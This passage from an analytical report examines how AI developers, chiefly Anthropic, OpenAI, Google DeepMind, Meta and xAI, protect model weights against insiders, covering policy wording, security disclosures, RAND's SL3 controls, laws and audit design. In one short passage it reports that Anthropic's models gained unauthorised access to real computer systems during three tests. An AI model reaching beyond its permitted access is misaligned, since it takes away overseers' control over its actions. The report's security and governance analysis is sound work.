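1. The policy promises protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Copies of Claude's weights run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
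3. A senior executive at one of these companies could order an espionage team to take the weights, and the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running server.
5. Anthropic is therefore breaking its promise, unless the cloud companies' staff count as insiders of the excluded kind. The policy never defines "insider", and most readers would take it to mean Anthropic's own staff.

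The critic thought such a theft was unlikely, and estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. But the critic complained that the policy promised something Anthropic could not deliver.

An Anthropic employee replied that the threat was out of scope because security specialists commonly use "insider" for anyone with authorised access, including people at partner companies. In later replies, the employee narrowed the term to people authorised to access the weights, but could not explain why the policy also referred to systems that process the weights. The employee also believed that Anthropic was well protected against partners' staff who had physical access to the machines but no authorisation to access the weights. A second employee said that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment.

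Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which have no mechanism for Amazon's staff to log in and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps. The design protects well against a dishonest administrator, but less well against a team that can open the case and attach a device to the memory.

Either reading of the footnote creates a problem for Anthropic. If "access to systems that process model weights" has its ordinary meaning, a technician who repairs the servers counts as a sophisticated insider, and the exclusion covers many people at other companies. The critic guessed that it covers 2,000 to 3,000 people in all, where most readers would have expected 50 to 100. If the phrase means only people authorised to use the weights, the technician is not excluded, and Anthropic has promised to resist physical attacks that chip makers exclude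 from their own guarantees.

The broad meaning of "insider" is better for designing security, since a technician at a partner company can do as much damage as one on the payroll. But a company that uses the broad meaning in an exclusion should say so. An auditor would have had to find out whom this standard covered before testing compliance with it.

### What version 3 of the policy changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the kind of promise the company makes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

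Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, treats insider threats very differently in the company's own plans and in its recommendations for industry. The company plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to log all critical development work, a state it calls "eyes on everything". AI would search the logs for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by people and by AI systems. The recommendations for industry apply once AI can replace a developer's whole research staff or has dramatically sped up progress. At that point, a developer should have security roughly at SL4 and be able to argue strongly that no malicious insider, including the chief executive, could get significant help in causing a catastrophe, even with the highest level of access.

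Anthropic now acknowledges the danger that its 2025 standard left out, but says it cannot commit on its own to the industry recommendations. It calls this a collective action problem, since a careful developer that paused would leave the least careful ones to set the pace. The argument is reasonable for a pause in development but weaker for internal security, because a company does not need its competitors' cooperation to stop its own chief executive from misusing a model. Internal security controls would slow its research somewhat, but much less than a pause would.

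Version 3 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic commits to maintaining the safeguards described in a report or reporting any noteworthy changes to them. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people could notice a false statement.

Outside checks are more limited. Roughly once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. The policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and redactions would prevent readers from judging the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, can also request a review. A developer could pass the yearly procedural check even if one engineer, acting alone, could still copy the model's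 weights.

### What Anthropic reported in August 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is closer to a progress report. The company had disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three tests. The post of 31 August described its response, along with a wider security effort that had begun in April. It reported that Anthropic had:

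- reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data
- set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default
- required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating
- retired some shared internal services and old infrastructure settings

Requiring services to identify themselves to each other is zero trust in its narrow sense. Reducing standing access does more to protect against insiders, but the post gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell how large the reduction was. People who can request temporary access would also still count as sophisticated insiders under the 2025 definition, however few have standing access.

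For this effort, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. A developer can therefore make substantial changes in a few months if its leaders accept product delays.

Anthropic acknowledged that this work had not covered its tests of models, especially those run by other organisations. The July incidents happened in an environment for such tests, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake. The company paused the outside cyber tests and resumed them after asking partners to follow a set of security practices. It also plans to work with METR on an independent review.

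In the Risk Report published the same month, Anthropic also admitted that its February report had not considered the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". A few contractors at data-labelling companies had also exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. The access remained open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April.

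These contractors were insiders the company had not considered a risk, and its own monitoring does not seem to have caught them first. An API key lets someone use a model but not copy it, so the harm was limited. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi called the report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. Having to make that assumption is a problem with every voluntary disclosure. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing embarrassing facts, since a company that hid such incidents would look safer.

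A single member of Congress can ask a company for more information but cannot compel it to reply. After the July disclosure, a follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach and whether the company could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

### What OpenAI says and what its former staff say

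The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists zero-trust principles, least privilege and independent security audits among its safeguards for highly capable models. It does not specify how many people can access the weights or whether any one of them acting alone could copy the weights.

By July 2025 OpenAI had reportedly gone beyond these general principles. Only vetted staff could discuss its o1 model while it was in development, and only in some parts of the office. The company kept critical systems offline, used fingerprint scans at some doors and required special permission for any internet connection.

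In accounts carried by The Indian Express in November 2026, three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked for security problems. Leopold Aschenbrenner had raised a broader concern in a 2023 internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", fearing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology.

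OpenAI says it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending against insiders, cybercriminals and states. Its spokesperson told Reuters that recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* reports that OpenAI used its own models to analyse the recorder and trace where it came from. This supports the claim that OpenAI can investigate an insider it has already detected, but is weaker evidence that it can stop one.

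The report that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August 2026 comes from a single anonymous source. If the figure is right, it is a serious commitment of staff, but like Anthropic's figure of 150 engineers, it measures effort rather than results.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. RAND requires protection against insiders only at SL3 and above, so Google DeepMind could follow its own recommendation for a model that could help with such weapons and still have no particular defence against its own staff. It may well have such defences, since Google has spent years on code review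 and insider detection, but the framework does not commit the company to them.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is much less specific. If a model reaches Meta's "high" risk threshold, the company limits access to a core research team and adds protection against hacking and copying. At the "critical" threshold, it stops development and limits access to a small number of experts. Meta does not describe how it would stop one of those experts from taking the model. It has also published the weights of many of its models, so theft is not a concern for those.

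In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI claimed that its security was strong enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its Grok model. An engineer acting alone is a non-state actor, so the claim should cover insiders, but xAI gave few details that an outsider could check. The same month, it sued Xuechen Li over the documents he allegedly copied. xAI's own allegations suggest that its general controls on outgoing files were weak, although the lawsuit does not disprove the claim about Grok, because documents are easier to take than weights.

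All these frameworks date from 2025, and the companies revise them often. Each company chose its own standard and wording, which makes their claims hard to compare.

### A common checklist for SL3

A shared list of controls would help with this. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (25 August 2026) proposes 262 controls adapted from NIST's general catalogue. They are meant to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders by addressing 31 attack vectors that these attackers could readily use. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

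That estimate comes from RAND, and no developer has publicly shown that it can do the work in that time. Even so, the estimate makes delay harder to excuse. A company with thousands of engineers that still lacks SL3 after two years has probably prioritized other work.

A checklist also gives auditors something definite to test, but a random sample can miss a serious fault. Suppose that 26 of the 262 controls do not work and an auditor tests 30 at random. The chance of finding at least one fault is about 96 per cent. If only one control is broken, the chance falls to 30/262, or about 11 per cent. An insider may need only one fault, such as a forgotten account that can copy checkpoints without a second approval. Auditors should therefore test every control that protects the weights directly and sample the rest.

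### Laws and voluntary agreements

California's SB 53 turns some voluntary statements into legal duties. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with it. However, the law lets each developer choose its level of protection, so a vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise one. The duty to report stolen weights applies only if the theft led to death or injury, so a developer that discovered a theft without such harm might not have to report it under that provision.

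The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about insiders. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to name the attackers they aim to stop, who must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The code's suggested measures include background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, a register of every device and location where the weights are stored, and encryption. Developers can use other measures that achieve the same aims. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

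The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and signing the code is one way to show compliance. Signatories send detailed reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which can include information that a company would not publish. The Commission has only been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use its powers.

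Illinois has chosen to check developers through audits. An audit can test the claims in a published framework, but its value depends on what the auditor does. An auditor can find out whether a two-person approval policy works by asking an engineer to try to copy a file alone, whereas reading the policy shows only that it exists.

The White House has relied on a signed accord, which President Trump reached with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". All five developers discussed here have now accepted the idea of an outside auditor. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that received a bad audit, or never hired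 an auditor, would mainly risk embarrassment.

### What other dangerous industries do

Other industries have faced the same problem for decades. In a RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, electricity networks, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

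They found that governments and industry bodies created these rules because they thought market forces would not produce enough security. The reason varied by industry. In electricity and card payments, one careless company could endanger all the others. A chemical site can endanger its neighbours, and more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a site that the rules were written to protect. Health and defence rules protect information that belongs to somebody else. An AI developer is most like a chemical site, because a theft of model weights could harm people who have no contract with the company and no say in its budget.

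Mitch and colleagues conclude that such a regime needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. If any of these is weak, fewer companies comply. The White House accord has the beginnings of verification but no legal means of enforcement.

They then compare four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Security and likely compliance | Burden on developers |
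|---|---|---|
| Security standards that a government agency enforces by law | High | High |
| Security approval as a condition of selling to the federal government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | None imposed |

These ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which existing regime produces the best security, because few companies publish the necessary data. They also spoke to few current employees of AI developers. Still, the order is plausible, and it implies that voluntary schemes are least suitable against the strongest attackers. Companies may leave a voluntary scheme if its requirements are too demanding, and protecting against states requires a great deal of work.

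Legal authority can also lapse. Congress let the chemical programme expire in July 2023, which ended compulsory inspections even though the sites were still as dangerous. Health-care law relies more on publicity. American hospitals must report large breaches of patient records, and the government lists them on a public website. That rule works best when the organisation notices the breach, and a developer may not know that an insider has copied a file.

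Nuclear regulation comes closest to testing whether the defences work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plants to defend against a specified set of attackers, who may have help from an insider. It publishes a general description of these attackers but keeps the details secret. About every three years, it stages a mock attack on each plant and publishes a summary of the results. In an equivalent test for AI, a regulator's team would try to remove a harmless file the size of a model, sometimes with help from an employee who has agreed to take part.

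### How much has to stay secret

Developers have good reasons to keep some of their defences secret. A foreign intelligence service could pick its targets from a list of the people who can approve access to the weights. If the alarm threshold were published, a thief could copy slowly enough to stay below it. Decoy files are useless once their names are public.

Secrecy also protects companies from criticism, and an outsider cannot easily tell which purpose it serves. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic included an appendix on the security of its weights and redacted a different appendix completely. Either decision may have been right, but readers of the public version cannot judge.

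A well-designed control depends on very few secrets. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, and the same test is useful for AI security. If hardware caps outgoing data so that copying a model takes a year, knowing the cap doesn't help a thief copy it faster. But if the company relies on noticing unusual traffic, a thief who knows what level triggers an alert can stay below it. A developer with strong preventive controls can therefore safely disclose more than one that relies on detection.

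Many useful facts would help the public more than they would help a thief:

| Claim | What a developer could publish | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can reach the weights | The number with standing access, and the number who can request access | Compare the live permissions with the approved list |
| Nobody can copy the weights alone | The number of emergency overrides in the past year | Ask an authorised engineer to try it with a dummy file |
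| Copying the weights would take months | The shortest time in which the smallest useful copy could leave | Send dummy data faster than the cap allows |
| Approvers read the requests | The share of planted improper requests that they rejected | Plant more requests without warning them |

An auditor can also read text that is withheld from the public. For a pilot report on the risks of its models, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the text it had redacted and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Under the current policy, Anthropic may withhold text in a full external review only for legal reasons, and reviewers publish their own findings, including whether they agree with the redactions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisations should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. These are good conditions for any security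 audit, but so far they apply to reports about risk and not to tests of the controls themselves.

Letting a developer choose and pay its own auditor remains a problem, because an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose the auditor and bill the developer. For the most important controls, it could appoint two. If each had a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw, both would miss it 9 per cent of the time, provided that they ran their own tests and did not just rely on the same briefing from the developer.

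Auditors also become insiders, since they learn where a developer's defences are weak. The developer should vet them, limit what they can see and monitor what they do, as it would for its own security staff. Most tests do not require access to the real weights, because auditors can test the defences just as well by trying to steal a dummy file of the same size that is stored and guarded in the same way.
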